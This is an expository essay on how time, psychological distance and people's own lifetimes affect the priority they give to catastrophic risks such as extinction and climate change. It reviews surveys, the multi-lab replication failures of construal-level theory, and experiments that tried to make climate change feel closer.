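# Psychological distance, personal lifetimes and the priority people give to uncertain catastrophic risks

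## What it means to give a catastrophic risk priority, and what would count as distortion

A catastrophic risk is a possible event that would kill or ruin the lives of a very large number of people. Examples include a severe pandemic, nuclear war, runaway climate change and the escape of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from human control. If the event would end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects, it is usually called an existential risk. Psychologists, economists and philosophers have asked why people who take these dangers seriously in conversation do so little about them. Several of their answers concern time. People may feel that the danger is remote, give less weight to harms that come later, or expect to die before the event happens.

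A person's priority for a risk is how much money, effort or political weight they give it compared with other matters. It can differ greatly from how likely or how worrying they say the risk is. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked Americans and Chinese people to estimate the chance that humanity dies out within about a century. The median American answer was 5% and the median Chinese answer 15%. Most respondents in both countries said extinction would be bad, and 92% of the Americans thought humanity could do something to lower the risk at least slightly. Yet when another 251 Americans ranked eight tasks for society, preventing extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. Voters seem to treat AI similarly.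 In a mid-2026 US poll reported in The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% called human extinction from AI likely, but 6% named AI among their two top issues.

Giving extinction risk low priority is not necessarily irrational. Someone can think extinction fairly likely and very bad and still believe that a dollar does more good in a hospital, or that people suffering now have the stronger claim. It helps to know which of several things a survey has measured before asking whether anyone has made a mistake.

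### Probability, severity, worry and priority

Judged probability is how likely a person thinks an event is within a stated period. Judged severity is how bad they think it would be if it happened. Worry is a feeling that may reflect either judgment or neither. A risk has priority for a person if they would give up other things to address it. Surveys often fail to distinguish these. Wilson, Zwickle and Walpole (2019), in *Developing a Broadly Applicable Measure of Risk Perception*, found that many questionnaires measure only probability, or refer to "risk" in general without specifying a dimension.

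In *Consequences of perceived risk*, Sjoberg (1999) reported that people rated some trivial risks, such as catching a cold, at least as high as deadly ones, such as getting AIDS. He concluded that perceived risk mostly follows probability, while demand for risk reduction mostly follows severity. Slovic (1999), in *Are trivial risks the greatest risks of all?*, replied that the result came from the study's design, because anyone asked to rate the "risk" of a cold will naturally think of how likely a cold is. He pointed out that other research had found that both probability and severity affect what people do to protect themselves, and that perceived risk predicts demand for risk reduction well. Slovic's objection is strong, and it is a good reason to specify what "risk" means when asking people to rate it.

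Lund, Nordfjærn and Rundmo found that younger people judged transport accidents more likely and worried more about injury than older people did, but demanded less mitigation. Younger people could therefore appear more or less concerned about safety than older people, depending on whether a survey measured worry or demand for mitigation.

Priority is also hard to measure, because the answer depends on whether the question makes people choose. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 183 Americans whether funding work against extinction mattered more than funding areas such as education and health care. The average answer was 5.4 on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant equally important, so respondents leaned towards funding the work against extinction. In one of the surveys by Coleman and colleagues, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be "the very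 highest priority" of governments and society. But people can agree with that statement without saying what should matter less. A ranking makes them place other things lower, so it is the better measure of priority, and extinction came sixth in the ranking.

Even when a survey asks people directly about trade-offs, a single average does not deserve much trust. Coleman and colleagues twice asked people to divide limited resources between extinction risks and ordinary social issues, on a scale from −3 (strongly favor the social issue) to +3 (strongly favor preventing extinction). An untreated group averaged +0.54 in January 2023, and another averaged −0.68 two months later. The January respondents had just read about a risk that would kill everyone on Earth, which may explain the gap, though the two surveys were not designed to be compared.

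### Expected loss and the hazard rate

One standard way to combine probability with severity is to multiply them, which gives the expected loss. Suppose a danger would kill all ten million inhabitants of a country and has a 0.5% chance of striking in any given year, provided it has not struck before. That yearly chance is its hazard rate. The expected loss over the coming year is 0.005 × 10,000,000, or 50,000 deaths, although the actual toll will be either zero or ten million.

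Life tables give yearly chances of the same kind. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) puts a 20-year-old American man's chance of dying before he turns 21 at about 0.1%. Small yearly chances add up over time. If the hazard stays at 0.5% a year, the country has a 99.5% chance of getting through one year and a 0.995ⁿ chance of getting through n years. The chance of disaster at some point in those n years is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, or about 5% over 10 years and 22% over 50. The same arithmetic applies to floods. FEMA's *What's Your Flood Risk?* gives homes in high-risk zones a one-in-four chance of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage, which corresponds to slightly under 1% a year.

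At American death rates, a 30-year-old in this country can expect about 50 more years of life and an 80-year-old about nine and a half, according to Arias and colleagues. If the latter is rounded to ten, the younger person has a 22% chance of experiencing the disaster and the older person a 5% chance. They face the same annual danger and may agree on every fact about it. Suppose a program would cut the hazard from 0.5% to 0.4% a year. It would lower the 30-year-old's chance of experiencing the disaster by about four percentage points and the 80-year-old's by about one, without counting the extra years the younger person stands to lose. The program would lower the country's expected loss by 10,000 deaths in its first year, whichever of them calculates it.

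The fourfold gap depends on the hazard being constant. If all the danger fell within the next few years, the two people would face nearly the same chance of experiencing it. If it could not begin for another fifteen years, most 80-year-olds would die before it began, since only about 17% live to 95. So the timing of a danger can affect a person's own exposure as much as its size does.

A probability also means little without a time window. In the survey *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, 395 Americans estimated the chance of human extinction over 50, 100 and 500 years, and their median answers were 1%, 5% and 20%. Taken at face value, the first two imply a yearly hazard about four times as high in the second half of the coming century as in the first. This is weak evidence, since these are medians of separate answers and people like round numbers, but it fits the idea that many people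 accept the danger and expect it to come later.

The evidence suggests that people do not set priorities by something like expected loss, or at least not from the probabilities they report. When Coleman and colleagues asked Americans how likely extinction would have to be this century to deserve top priority, the median answer was 30%. In an experiment with 1,000 people, half first answered the same question about a risk to a city of one million. The contrast made the stakes of extinction plainer and lowered the median threshold from 20% to 9.5%, but it barely changed the priority people gave to extinction risk. The standardized effect on priority (d), the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the spread of scores, was 0.07, where 0.2 already counts as small.

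In another experiment, a lesson of 10 to 15 minutes on multiplying probabilities by consequences changed neither priority nor the threshold, but it lowered the median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%. Coleman and colleagues allow that participants may have been unable to apply the lesson to extinction, or may already have reasoned that way. The unchanged priority in the city experiment is harder to explain in these ways, because the threshold did shift there. These results don't show that anyone made an error, because expected loss is only one of several standards of rational choice, and others give extra weight to the worst outcomes or to precaution.

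### How time can lower priority

A person could accept all the figures in the example and still give nothing to prevention. Five possible reasons have to do with time, and they differ in what would change the person's mind.

| Route | What the person thinks or does | What would raise the priority |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the event is far off | Expects nothing before 2080 | Evidence that it could come by 2035 |
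| Lower weight on later harms | Counts a death in 2060 for less than a death today | An earlier date, or a change in values |
| Feeling of remoteness | Knows the odds, but the event seems unreal | A vivid or local account, if the theory is right |
| Lack of attention | Agrees when asked, then thinks of other things | News, reminders, a deadline |
| Expecting to be dead | Sets aside whatever comes after their own death | A longer life expectancy, or concern for survivors |

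Discounting means giving a benefit or harm less weight the later it comes, and economists have several formulas for it. Part of it may reflect doubt about whether the harm will happen. Pure time preference is the part that remains without that doubt, when people care less about something only because it is later. Psychological distance is the feeling that something is remote, whether in time, space, social closeness or likelihood. A person's lifetime horizon is the point at which they expect to die, when that point limits what they count as mattering to them.

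A survey that records only low priority doesn't show which of these routes led to it. One person may follow several, and the routes differ between people. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, a summary of research by Matthew Billet and colleagues, reports that nearly a third of 1,409 Americans in a national sample believed the world will end within their lifetime. If these people give prevention low priority, the reason is very unlikely to be that they expect to miss the event. Respondents who believed the end was near and that humans were causing it saw more risk in global threats and backed more extreme action, while those who thought divine forces controlled it were less likely to support prevention. These are correlations, but they suggest that nearness matters less to people who think nobody can change the outcome.

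### A test for distortion

Of the five routes, only the belief that the event is far off is a claim about the event, so it needs its own test. That belief is distorted if it changes with something irrelevant to whether or when the event will happen. The idea comes from epistemology, where Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, defines an irrelevant influence as one that affects a person's belief without bearing on its truth. Her main example is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that people trained at Oxford tended to accept a certain distinction about meaning, while people trained at Harvard tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen's own training at Oxford gave him no reason to think the distinction was sound.

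On this definition, a factor can be relevant to one belief and irrelevant to another. For example, a woman's age is relevant to whether a pandemic will come in her lifetime, but not to whether one will come by 2060.

Vavova adds that learning of such an influence undermines a belief only when the influence is evidence of error. Older people might give later dates for a catastrophe than younger people do because they remember earlier alarms that came to nothing, and that memory is evidence. A gap between age groups is therefore a reason to look further. It is a distortion if the estimates still differ by age among people with the same evidence.

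Weightings need another standard, since no fact about the event can make them right or wrong. The statistician Leonard Savage conceded that preferences are subjective and so cannot be in error, but added that "in a different, more subtle sense they can be." *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) reports an experiment designed to detect errors of this kind. Subjects first said which rules they wanted their choices to obey. One rule was that anybody who picks A over B and B over C should pick A over C. Subjects wanted such rules about 85% of the time and deliberately perverse versions only about 10% of the time, so they were not just agreeing with whatever was on the screen. They then chose between lotteries with small cash prizes, and often broke the rules they had endorsed. Once they saw the conflict, they changed their choices in 47% of cases, gave up the rule in 13%, and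 left the inconsistency in just over a third.

Small lotteries differ greatly from pandemics, so there is no reason to expect the same percentages, but the procedure carries over well enough. A weighting is distorted only if it is inconsistent or conflicts with values the person holds on reflection. An unusual, selfish or short-sighted weighting may be morally wrong, but that alone does not make it distorted.

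An invented case shows how the test applies. A retired nurse of 70 hears from her doctor that she has about three years to live. She puts the chance of a pandemic worse than COVID-19 by 2050 at 4%. A month later, the doctor discovers that the laboratory mixed up two scans and tells her she can expect the usual sixteen years. Her estimate rises to 15%, although she has learned nothing new about viruses. Her belief is distorted, because the corrected scan is not evidence about whether such a pandemic will happen by 2050. She would be right to raise only her estimate of the chance that she will live to see one.

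The other case is a widower of 80 who accepts the 0.5% hazard and leaves his savings to a local hospice. He leaves nothing for prevention because he will be dead. If he cares about people who are suffering now, and would say the same after a long argument, his weighting is not distorted. But suppose he has also set up a trust that his granddaughter cannot touch until 2060, because her life then matters to him as much as her life today. He can no longer say that nothing after his death concerns him. If a friend points this out and he moves some of the money to prevention, the original split was a mistake by his own standards. He might instead reply that he cares about 2060 but that his savings are too small to reduce the danger. That is a belief about what money can do, and it can be checked against the evidence.

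## Construal-level theory: the claim that distant events are thought about abstractly

Much of the scientific case that people neglect risks because they seem remote comes from construal-level theory, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed from the late 1990s onwards. A construal is the picture a person forms of an event, and its level is how abstract (high) or concrete (low) that picture is. Trope and Liberman proposed that people picture events more abstractly the more distant the events feel, and that this affects their choices. Psychologists have published hundreds of experiments on the theory, and some campaigners have used it to argue for making climate change feel close. The largest attempts to repeat the experiments have found very small effects or none. Even if the theory were right, it would not clearly predict that people neglect remote catastrophes.

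### From distance to abstraction to choice

The theory starts from the fact that people directly experience only themselves, here and now. Anything else they think about is distant from them in time, space, social relation or likelihood. Trope and Liberman expected these four distances to affect thinking in similar ways, because people measure them all from the same point.

According to construal-level theory, people think about distant events more abstractly, keeping the central features and leaving out the details. Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues (2015), in *The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction*, give the example of a piece of pie, which someone can think of as a homemade blueberry pie with a lattice crust or simply as dessert. Their explanation for the link to distance is that abstract descriptions hold across more situations, so they are more useful for thinking about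 times and places whose details nobody knows yet. Asking a friend to play a CD makes sense only if the friend has one, whereas asking for some music makes sense almost anywhere. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, use the example of a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest might think of a couple celebrating their love. The day before, the same guest is thinking about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel.

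The last step links abstraction to choice. Someone who pictures an option abstractly should give more weight to how good the outcome would be (its desirability) and less to how easily they could get it (its feasibility). Todorov, Goren and Trope tested this in 2007 by asking people whether they would sign up for promotional campaigns that were either very likely or very unlikely to go ahead. According to Soderberg and colleagues, people were more willing to join a desirable campaign when it was unlikely to happen, and less willing to join an easy one when it was unlikely to happen, if ease was its main attraction.

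An experiment that measures how abstractly people think tests only whether distance makes their thinking more abstract. If an experiment measures choices instead, it can show that distance affects them, but not whether it does so through abstraction or in some other way.

The usual measure of abstraction is the Behavior Identification Form, a questionnaire that Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner published in 1989. It offers two descriptions of each of 25 everyday activities. For "locking a door", the concrete description is "putting a key in the lock" and the abstract one is "securing the house". A person's score is the number of abstract descriptions they choose. The form therefore measures whether people think about why or how they do something, which is only part of what Trope and Liberman meant by abstraction. For instance, they also expected people to sort distant things into broader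 categories.

### What the theory implies for an uncertain disaster

In construal-level theory, a gamble's payoff is a matter of desirability and the odds of winning are a matter of feasibility. The payoff should therefore count for more, and the odds for less, when people will not play until much later. Sagristano, Trope and Liberman (2002), in *Time-Dependent Gambling*, reported that people's preferences did change in this way.

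A possible catastrophe resembles a gamble in which the payoff is an enormous loss. Suppose someone scores two dangers from 0 to 10, giving a local flood 3 for severity and 8 for likelihood, and a pandemic 9 and 2. If both dangers are close and the person weights severity at 40% and likelihood at 60%, the flood scores higher, 6.0 to 4.8. If both are 20 years away and the weights shift, as the theory predicts, to 70% and 30%, the pandemic scores higher, 6.9 to 4.5. These numbers are invented, but any shift of weight from likelihood to severity will favor severe, unlikely dangers over mild, likely ones.

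Low likelihood should have the same effect, because the theory treats it as another kind of distance. People should picture an event with a 1% chance more abstractly than one with a 50% chance, and so think more about how bad it would be. On a straightforward reading, distance should make people give catastrophes more weight compared with ordinary dangers.

The theory implies neglect of distant risks only with further assumptions. Perhaps people act on a danger only when it frightens them, and abstract pictures are not frightening. Or perhaps the costs of prevention matter more to people because they pay now and benefit later, so they might picture the costs in detail and the benefits vaguely. Someone could approve of preventing pandemics and still object to paying for better ventilation in the local school. Both ideas are plausible, but the theory does not specify how strong either effect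 would be.

The comparison with gambles may also fail, because the odds of winning are a means to something the player wants. People don't think of the chance of a pandemic that way, so it is unclear whether the chance of a disaster counts as a matter of feasibility. The theory also concerns how people divide weight between stakes and odds, so a person could think more about the stakes of a distant danger and still care less about the danger as a whole because it is later.

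The economist Robin Hanson brought the theory into debate about the long-term future through essays on his blog, *Overcoming Bias*, beginning in the late 2000s. He called concrete thinking "near" and abstract thinking "far", and argued that people think about the distant future in far mode, giving more weight to ideals and broad theories than to practical details. He was criticizing the quality of people's thinking, which does not imply that they give the future low priority. His argument also depends on the claim that distance makes thinking more abstract, which was better supported when he began writing than it is now.

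### Large effects in small studies

Liberman and Trope published the first test in 1998. They asked 32 people to imagine doing 19 of the activities on the Behavior Identification Form either "tomorrow" or "next year". Those who imagined doing them next year chose more abstract descriptions. Calderon and colleagues calculated a large effect from the published statistics (d = 0.92), but the estimate was very imprecise because there were so few people. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.18 to 1.66.

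Other experiments found similar effects for physical distance and probability, using different measures. New York University students described a video in more abstract language if they thought it came from the university's campus in Florence rather than from Manhattan. In another study, people tried to recognize objects in fragmented pictures, which requires seeing the whole rather than the parts. They did this more abstractly if they believed they had a 5% rather than a 95% chance of having to take the full test later.

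Soderberg and colleagues combined 267 experiments from 106 papers. The average effect (Hedges' g, which is d corrected for small samples) was 0.475 in the studies that measured abstraction and 0.526 in those that measured later judgments and behavior. Both are medium-sized by the usual conventions. Researchers who had trained with Trope or Liberman found about the same effect on abstraction as independent researchers (0.469 and 0.482), and the effects did not shrink over the years.

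But studies with small effects seemed to be missing. If journals published everything, the results of small studies would scatter evenly above and below the true effect, and these results did not. A standard correction, which adds hypothetical studies until the scatter is even, added 39 studies and lowered the effect on abstraction to 0.299. For judgments and behavior, it added 59 and lowered the effect to 0.383.

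Soderberg and colleagues preferred their uncorrected figures. They pointed out that real differences between studies can also make the scatter uneven, which would make the correction too large. They also argued that unreliable questionnaires make effects look smaller than they are, which would partly offset any bias from missing studies. They conceded that they could not tell which error was larger, so the second argument gives little reason to trust 0.475 in particular.

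Maier and colleagues reanalyzed the same data in an unpublished 2024 preprint, averaging over several statistical models, including models of publication bias. According to Calderon and colleagues, the corrected effect of distance on abstraction was near zero. Maier and colleagues also found far more positive results in the literature than studies of that size should produce.

*Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, a blog post criticizing this family of methods, argues that they can pull an estimate toward zero twice, first through the analyst's starting assumptions about the likely size of an effect and again through the weight given to the possibility of no effect. A result near zero therefore doesn't by itself show that there is no effect.

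On the same blog, Schimmack (2022), in *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit*, had already attacked the theory with a different method. He collected 3,970 test results from 200 articles and estimated from their strength that only about 14% of the tests behind such a literature should have reached statistical significance. The estimate for Trope's own articles was also 14%, although 74% of the reported tests were significant. The obvious explanation is that researchers reported their significant results and left out many others. Schimmack's count is rough, because it includes tests that had nothing to do with the theory. He also predicted that a large replication, then in preparation, would find an effect below d = 0.2.

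### Seventy-eight laboratories

Calderon and colleagues collected the data for that replication between July 2023 and October 2024, with 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions and 11,775 participants. It was a registered report, so reviewers assessed the plan before the researchers collected data. This leaves researchers much less room to choose an analysis that gives the result they want.

The team first tested five measures of abstraction by directly asking people to imagine events in abstract or concrete terms. Only the Behavior Identification Form worked as intended on a computer, and the instructions had a large effect on its scores (d = 1.42). The team then assigned each participant to one of four experiments. The experiments on time and space closely repeated earlier studies. The team found no suitable studies to repeat for social distance and likelihood, so it adapted the same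 designs. In the table, a positive number means that distance led people to choose more abstract descriptions, as the theory predicts.

| Kind of distance | What participants imagined | Original d | New d | New d, corrected for wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Doing things tomorrow or next year | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Space | Moving to a home near their own city or near a distant one | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
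| Social | A person similar or dissimilar to themselves | None | −0.27 | 0.006 |
| Likelihood | A 95% or 5% chance of having to help a friend move | None | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Only time had a statistically detectable effect in the predicted direction, and it was tiny. People who imagined next year chose an average of 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19, compared with 9.09 for those who imagined tomorrow. The effect was about 9% as large as in the original study. Five of the 19 activities clearly showed it, and another five clearly showed the opposite.

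Social distance seemed to make people think more concretely, but the effect disappeared when the team corrected for a flaw in the form. The form's abstract descriptions tend to sound more positive than its concrete ones, and people prefer positive descriptions for someone who resembles them. The same correction raised the effect of time to 0.12, which is still well below what psychologists usually call small.

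For uncertain disasters, the result for likelihood matters as much as the result for time. People rated a 5% chance as feeling much more distant than a 95% chance, but the difference had no detectable effect on how abstractly they thought. Likelihood may not be a distance in the same sense as time. The preprint *Temporal, but neither social nor hypothetical, distance maps onto spatial distance* re-examined earlier evidence that people map all the other kinds of distance onto physical distance, and found the link only for time.

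The earlier studies' small samples help to explain why they found much larger effects. Researchers would need 4,927 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.08, but the median earlier experiment on distance and abstraction had 70. A study that small can reach statistical significance only if the effect it measures happens to be many times larger than 0.08. If journals publish mainly significant results, the average published effect will be much too high, even if every researcher is honest.

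*Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory (2025)*, a conference presentation from a separate project, reported replications of 20 published studies chosen at random. The random selection makes it harder to argue that the replicators picked unrepresentative studies. The samples were 2.5 times the original size, with 6,513 participants in all. Nineteen of the 20 replications failed, and the average effect was a correlation below 0.10 (a d of less than about 0.2).

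### The defense of the theory

Defenders of the theory blame the multi-lab study's methods. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary on the study, argues that many participants were inattentive, that some answered in a language other than their own, and that some translations failed to convey the point of the original materials. It calls the instructions meant to create distance confusing, weak or confounded with how pleasant something sounded. It also says that the questions meant to check those instructions tested different ones from those used in the study.

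The commentary also presents a reanalysis of some of the multi-lab data and a new replication, both of which show an effect of temporal distance on abstraction. It cites recent preregistered studies with larger samples as further evidence, and restates the reason for expecting an effect, that abstract features change less over distance than concrete ones. It argues that the failure is more informative about how to run multi-lab replications than about the theory, and proposes two changes to the format.

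Checks in the original report address some of these objections. About 17% of participants could not correctly say what they had been asked to imagine, but the effect of time was still 0.08 when they were excluded. Calderon and colleagues found no sign that the effects differed between languages, between countries, or between people who took part online and those who came to a laboratory, although Soderberg and colleagues had found weaker effects online. Participants also rated next year as considerably more distant than tomorrow (d = 0.98), and the laboratories where the instructions seemed to work best did not find larger effects.

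Other objections remain. Comparing languages cannot show whether people working in their second language misunderstood the task. Each participant also rated the distances from an experiment they had not taken part in. This kept their earlier answers from influencing the ratings, but it meant nobody measured how distant the activities felt to the people who chose descriptions of them.

Both sides have data showing that people think slightly more abstractly about next year than about tomorrow. They disagree about whether the effect would be much larger among attentive native speakers given better instructions. It would have to be several times larger to approach the older estimates, and even then it would not support the claim that likelihood affects thinking in the same way as time.

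*Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, another commentary, also raises questions about design and measurement, but argues that psychologists should reconsider how they revise and keep theories as evidence accumulates, rather than treat the results as a simple pass or fail. Construal-level theory would be a good place to start. Trope and Liberman never specified how abstraction should rise with each extra week or year, so a very small effect does not strictly contradict their theory. But because the theory is compatible with effects of both 0.08 and 0.92, it is little help in predicting how anyone will respond to a distant danger.

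### Choices, age and long delays

The multi-lab study measured abstraction but not later choices, so distance may still affect what people decide. The results limit how much of that effect could occur through abstraction. Suppose distance raises abstraction by 0.08 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of abstraction changes a choice by half a standard deviation, which would be a strong link. Distance would then change the choice by only 0.04 standard deviations through abstraction.

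Yet the average effect on judgments and behavior in the meta-analysis was 0.526, or 0.383 after correction for publication bias. That bias may have inflated the effect by far more than the correction removed. Distance may also affect choices for reasons unrelated to abstraction, or the Behavior Identification Form may not measure the kind of abstraction that matters. Calderon and colleagues raise the same puzzle and urge researchers to look for explanations that do not depend on construal-level theory.

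Calderon and colleagues' participants were also young, with an average age of 21.6 and a median of 20, so very few of them would have thought they might not live to see the next year. An 80-year-old might picture even the fairly near future differently, but the study provides little evidence about this.

The short delays are a more serious problem for applying the theory to catastrophes. "Next year" was the furthest point in both the 1998 experiment and its replication. In the vast majority of the temporal studies that Soderberg and colleagues collected, the near and far conditions were no more than a year apart, though a handful had gaps of close to ten years.

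Soderberg and colleagues found that studies with longer gaps produced larger effects, but they restricted this analysis to gaps of up to 365 days to avoid going beyond their data. Within that range, each extra day added roughly 0.001 to the effect. At that rate, a gap of 30 years would produce an effect of about 11, roughly twelve times the size of the one Liberman and Trope found in 1998. No psychological experiment produces an effect that large, so the trend must level off somewhere, and there are too few ten-year studies to show where. It could level off within a few years, in which case people would picture a disaster in 2060 no more abstractly than one in 2035.

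## Climate change and the attempt to make distant risks feel close

Much advice on communicating climate change assumes that people see it as remote, that this makes them do less about it, and that making it feel closer would make them do more. In UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'*, the psychologist Ben Newell notes that the Australian Psychological Society recommends stressing local effects, such as the growing number of extremely hot days in a person's town. The news site Grist found the same idea in a handbook for members of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science.

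The failed replications of construal-level theory do not settle whether this argument is right, because remoteness could discourage action without making anyone think more abstractly. But researchers have tested the argument's premises directly. Most people already think climate change is happening nearby. Those who see it as distant tend to do less about it, but attempts to make it seem closer have had almost no effect on action.

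### How surveys measure distance

*The Psychological Distance of Climate Change* (Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2012) was the first detailed attempt to measure all four kinds of distance for climate change. Interviewers questioned 1,822 people in Britain early in 2010. The table paraphrases some of the questions.

| Kind of distance | Statement or question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Space | It will mostly affect places far from here | 32% agreed, 49% disagreed |
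| Space | It is likely to affect my local area | 53% agreed, 30% disagreed |
| Social | It is likely to have a big impact on people like me | 45% agreed, 32% disagreed |
| Social | It will mostly affect developing countries | 46% agreed, 36% disagreed |
| Time | When will Britain start feeling the effects? | 41% said it already was |
| Likelihood | People exaggerate how serious it is | 40% agreed |

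On most of these questions, more people saw climate change as close than as distant. Many also expected it to hit developing countries hardest, which is compatible with expecting some harm at home. According to a researcher interviewed by Grist, publications had cited the paper more than 1,300 times by 2023, often as if it had found that Britons thought climate change was far away.

The wording of survey questions can make people seem to feel more distant from climate change than they do. Keller, Marsh and colleagues (2022), in *A systematic review of the psychological distance of climate change*, examined 84 studies and found that several asked whether the effects would be mostly nearby or mostly far away. A woman who expects floods both in her own town and in Bangladesh would have to deny that the effects will be mostly nearby, and would therefore be scored as seeing climate change as distant.

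Questions about likelihood can measure skepticism about climate science instead of distance. Seventy percent of the Britons said they were uncertain what the effects of climate change would be, but Spence and colleagues left this question out of their uncertainty scale because the answers fitted poorly with those to the other four. Those four asked whether the climate is changing, whether humans are the cause, whether scientists agree and whether people exaggerate the problem, so the resulting scale mainly measures skepticism. Someone who thinks climate change is a hoax will score as very distant from it, even though he rejects the danger altogether rather than seeing it as remote.

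### Most people already think it is nearby

*The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) reviewed opinion polls and earlier studies and concluded that most people see climate change as happening now and close by. *Do we really think climate change is a distant threat?* (Reynolds, 2024) gives some of the review's figures. Of the 27 polls covered, 12 consistently found majorities who thought climate change had already begun or would begin within a few years, both in their country and in their local area. In one poll, 82% of Europeans, 76% of Americans and 98% of Chinese respondents said it was affecting their everyday lives.

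The answers depend heavily on the question. In a British poll that Reynolds also cites, only 21% said climate change had already affected them significantly. The claim that people see climate change as distant is wrong about most people, but a sizable minority do see it that way. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, cite surveys in which about 40% of Americans reported little or no impact on their communities and did not expect much in the next 30 years.

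Polls of this kind mostly measure where and when people believe the effects occur. But a person can know that summers are getting hotter without feeling that this has much to do with her. People may also think of heat waves as a present danger and the collapse of food supplies as a problem for the next century. A question about climate change in general does not separate the two, although only the collapse would count as a catastrophe in the sense used here.

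For the same reason, the polls are weak evidence of how remote other catastrophic risks seem. Climate change is gradual, and people can already observe some of its effects. A nuclear war has no mild early stage that people could notice in their own town, so they might see it as much more remote.

### People who see it as distant do less

*Does psychological distance to climate change affect climate action?* (Langlais, Mauduy and colleagues, 2026) combined 40 studies that measured both distance and action, with 36,305 participants. People who saw climate change as more distant tended to do less about it, with a correlation of −0.24. Differences in distance therefore accounted for about 6% of the differences in action (the square of the correlation).

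The British survey fits this pattern, with one exception. People were more worried, and more prepared to cut their energy use, if they thought climate change would come soon, was certain, and would affect their area and people like them. But people who thought it would mostly affect developing countries were also more prepared to cut their energy use, once Spence and colleagues controlled for the other kinds of distance. According to Reynolds, the Dutch review found other cases in which people who expected serious harm to society but little to themselves strongly supported climate policies. Perhaps they thought harm to poorer people was a stronger reason to act, in which case social distance would not have made them care less.

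A correlation cannot show that remoteness reduces action. Skepticism probably explains some of the correlation, because skeptics score as distant on many questionnaires and have little reason to act. Action may also affect beliefs. The neuroscientist Kris De Meyer told Grist that people often act first and then adopt beliefs that justify their actions. A family that has paid for solar panels, for example, has a motive to regard climate change as urgent. If either explanation is correct, making climate change feel closer will not necessarily lead anyone to do more.

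### Experiments that bring the danger closer

Experiments avoid these problems by randomly assigning people to see a near or a distant version of the danger. When Langlais and colleagues combined 34 such experiments, with 57,855 participants, the average effect on action was a correlation of 0.03 (a d of about 0.06), which is much too small to notice in everyday life. If remoteness caused the whole correlation in the surveys, experiments that made the danger seem much less remote should have had larger effects.

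The studies behind this average differed considerably. Attempts to change several kinds of distance at once worked better than attempts to change one. An exploratory analysis also suggested that the correlation could exceed 0.10 (a d of about 0.2) for people's own intentions under the best conditions. However, patterns found in exploratory analyses often fail to replicate, and people can easily fail to act on their intentions.

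In the most common kind of experiment, people read or watch a report about either local or faraway effects of climate change. *“Proximising” climate change reconsidered* (Brügger, Morton and Dessai, 2016) describes two such experiments, the first with 80 British students and the second with 330 British residents. Reports about local effects did not make either group more willing to act or more supportive of climate policies. Brügger and colleagues had argued that construal-level theory gives no reason to expect this result to be different. On their reading, distance changes which considerations people rely on, with fear mattering more when the danger is close and skepticism when it is distant.

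Keller and colleagues describe a further analysis by Brügger that suggests how opposing reactions could produce a null result. Local information made people think the risk was greater, which made them more willing to act. But people also disliked the information, and those who disliked it saw less risk and were less willing to act.

Comparing local with faraway effects doesn't isolate distance, because a report on the United States and a report on Indonesia also differ in other ways. Schuldt, Rickard and Yang avoided this problem by keeping the place the same. As Keller and colleagues explain, Americans scrolled across a computer map from their home to the Maldives, a low-lying island country. Some used a zoomed-out map, which took less scrolling than the zoomed-in map the others used. Less scrolling made the Maldives feel closer (d = 0.45 in one study and 0.33 in another). It also affected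 how abstractly people thought about climate change, but not how much they supported climate policies.

Yang and colleagues repeated the task with two groups of students in Singapore. The map again changed how far away the Maldives felt, but this time it had no detectable effect on abstraction. In one group, the short trip increased support for climate policies among liberals. In the other, liberals supported the policies more than conservatives did, whichever map they used. An effect that appears in one political group in one of two samples could easily be due to chance.

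One early experiment found the opposite effect. Spence and Pidgeon (2010), in *Framing and communicating climate change*, gave 161 British students the same information about climate change but presented the effects as either near or distant. Those who saw the distant version thought the effects were more severe. This is consistent with the idea that distance draws attention to how bad an outcome would be, and it counts against the assumption that a remote danger must seem less serious.

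Some experiments may have failed because they did not change how distant climate change felt. Among the studies comparing near and distant effects, Keller and colleagues found 23 that checked whether felt distance had changed. Thirteen had changed every kind of distance they aimed at, seven had changed some and three none. Seger, Burkardt and colleagues (2026), in *Whose house is on fire; when will we fail?*, also reported inconsistent changes in felt distance after trying to make climate change seem closer socially and in time. But support for policies hardly changed even in the map experiments, which did make a place feel closer.

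### Tests in 63 countries, and letters from 2050

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), the largest single test, compared 11 ways of encouraging climate action among 59,440 people in 63 countries. Reducing psychological distance strengthened belief in climate change more than any other method, but only by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. Belief already averaged about 86 points, leaving little room for it to rise.

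Vlasceanu and colleagues also measured how much effort people would make. Participants could complete up to eight pages of a tedious number-searching task, and each page paid for planting a real tree. No method led people to plant more trees than a control group did, and the group that had worked on reducing distance appeared to plant fewer. The methods that lowered tree planting were also the ones that took longest, so participants may have run out of patience. When the researchers adjusted for time, five methods seemed to increase tree planting, but reducing distance was not one of them.

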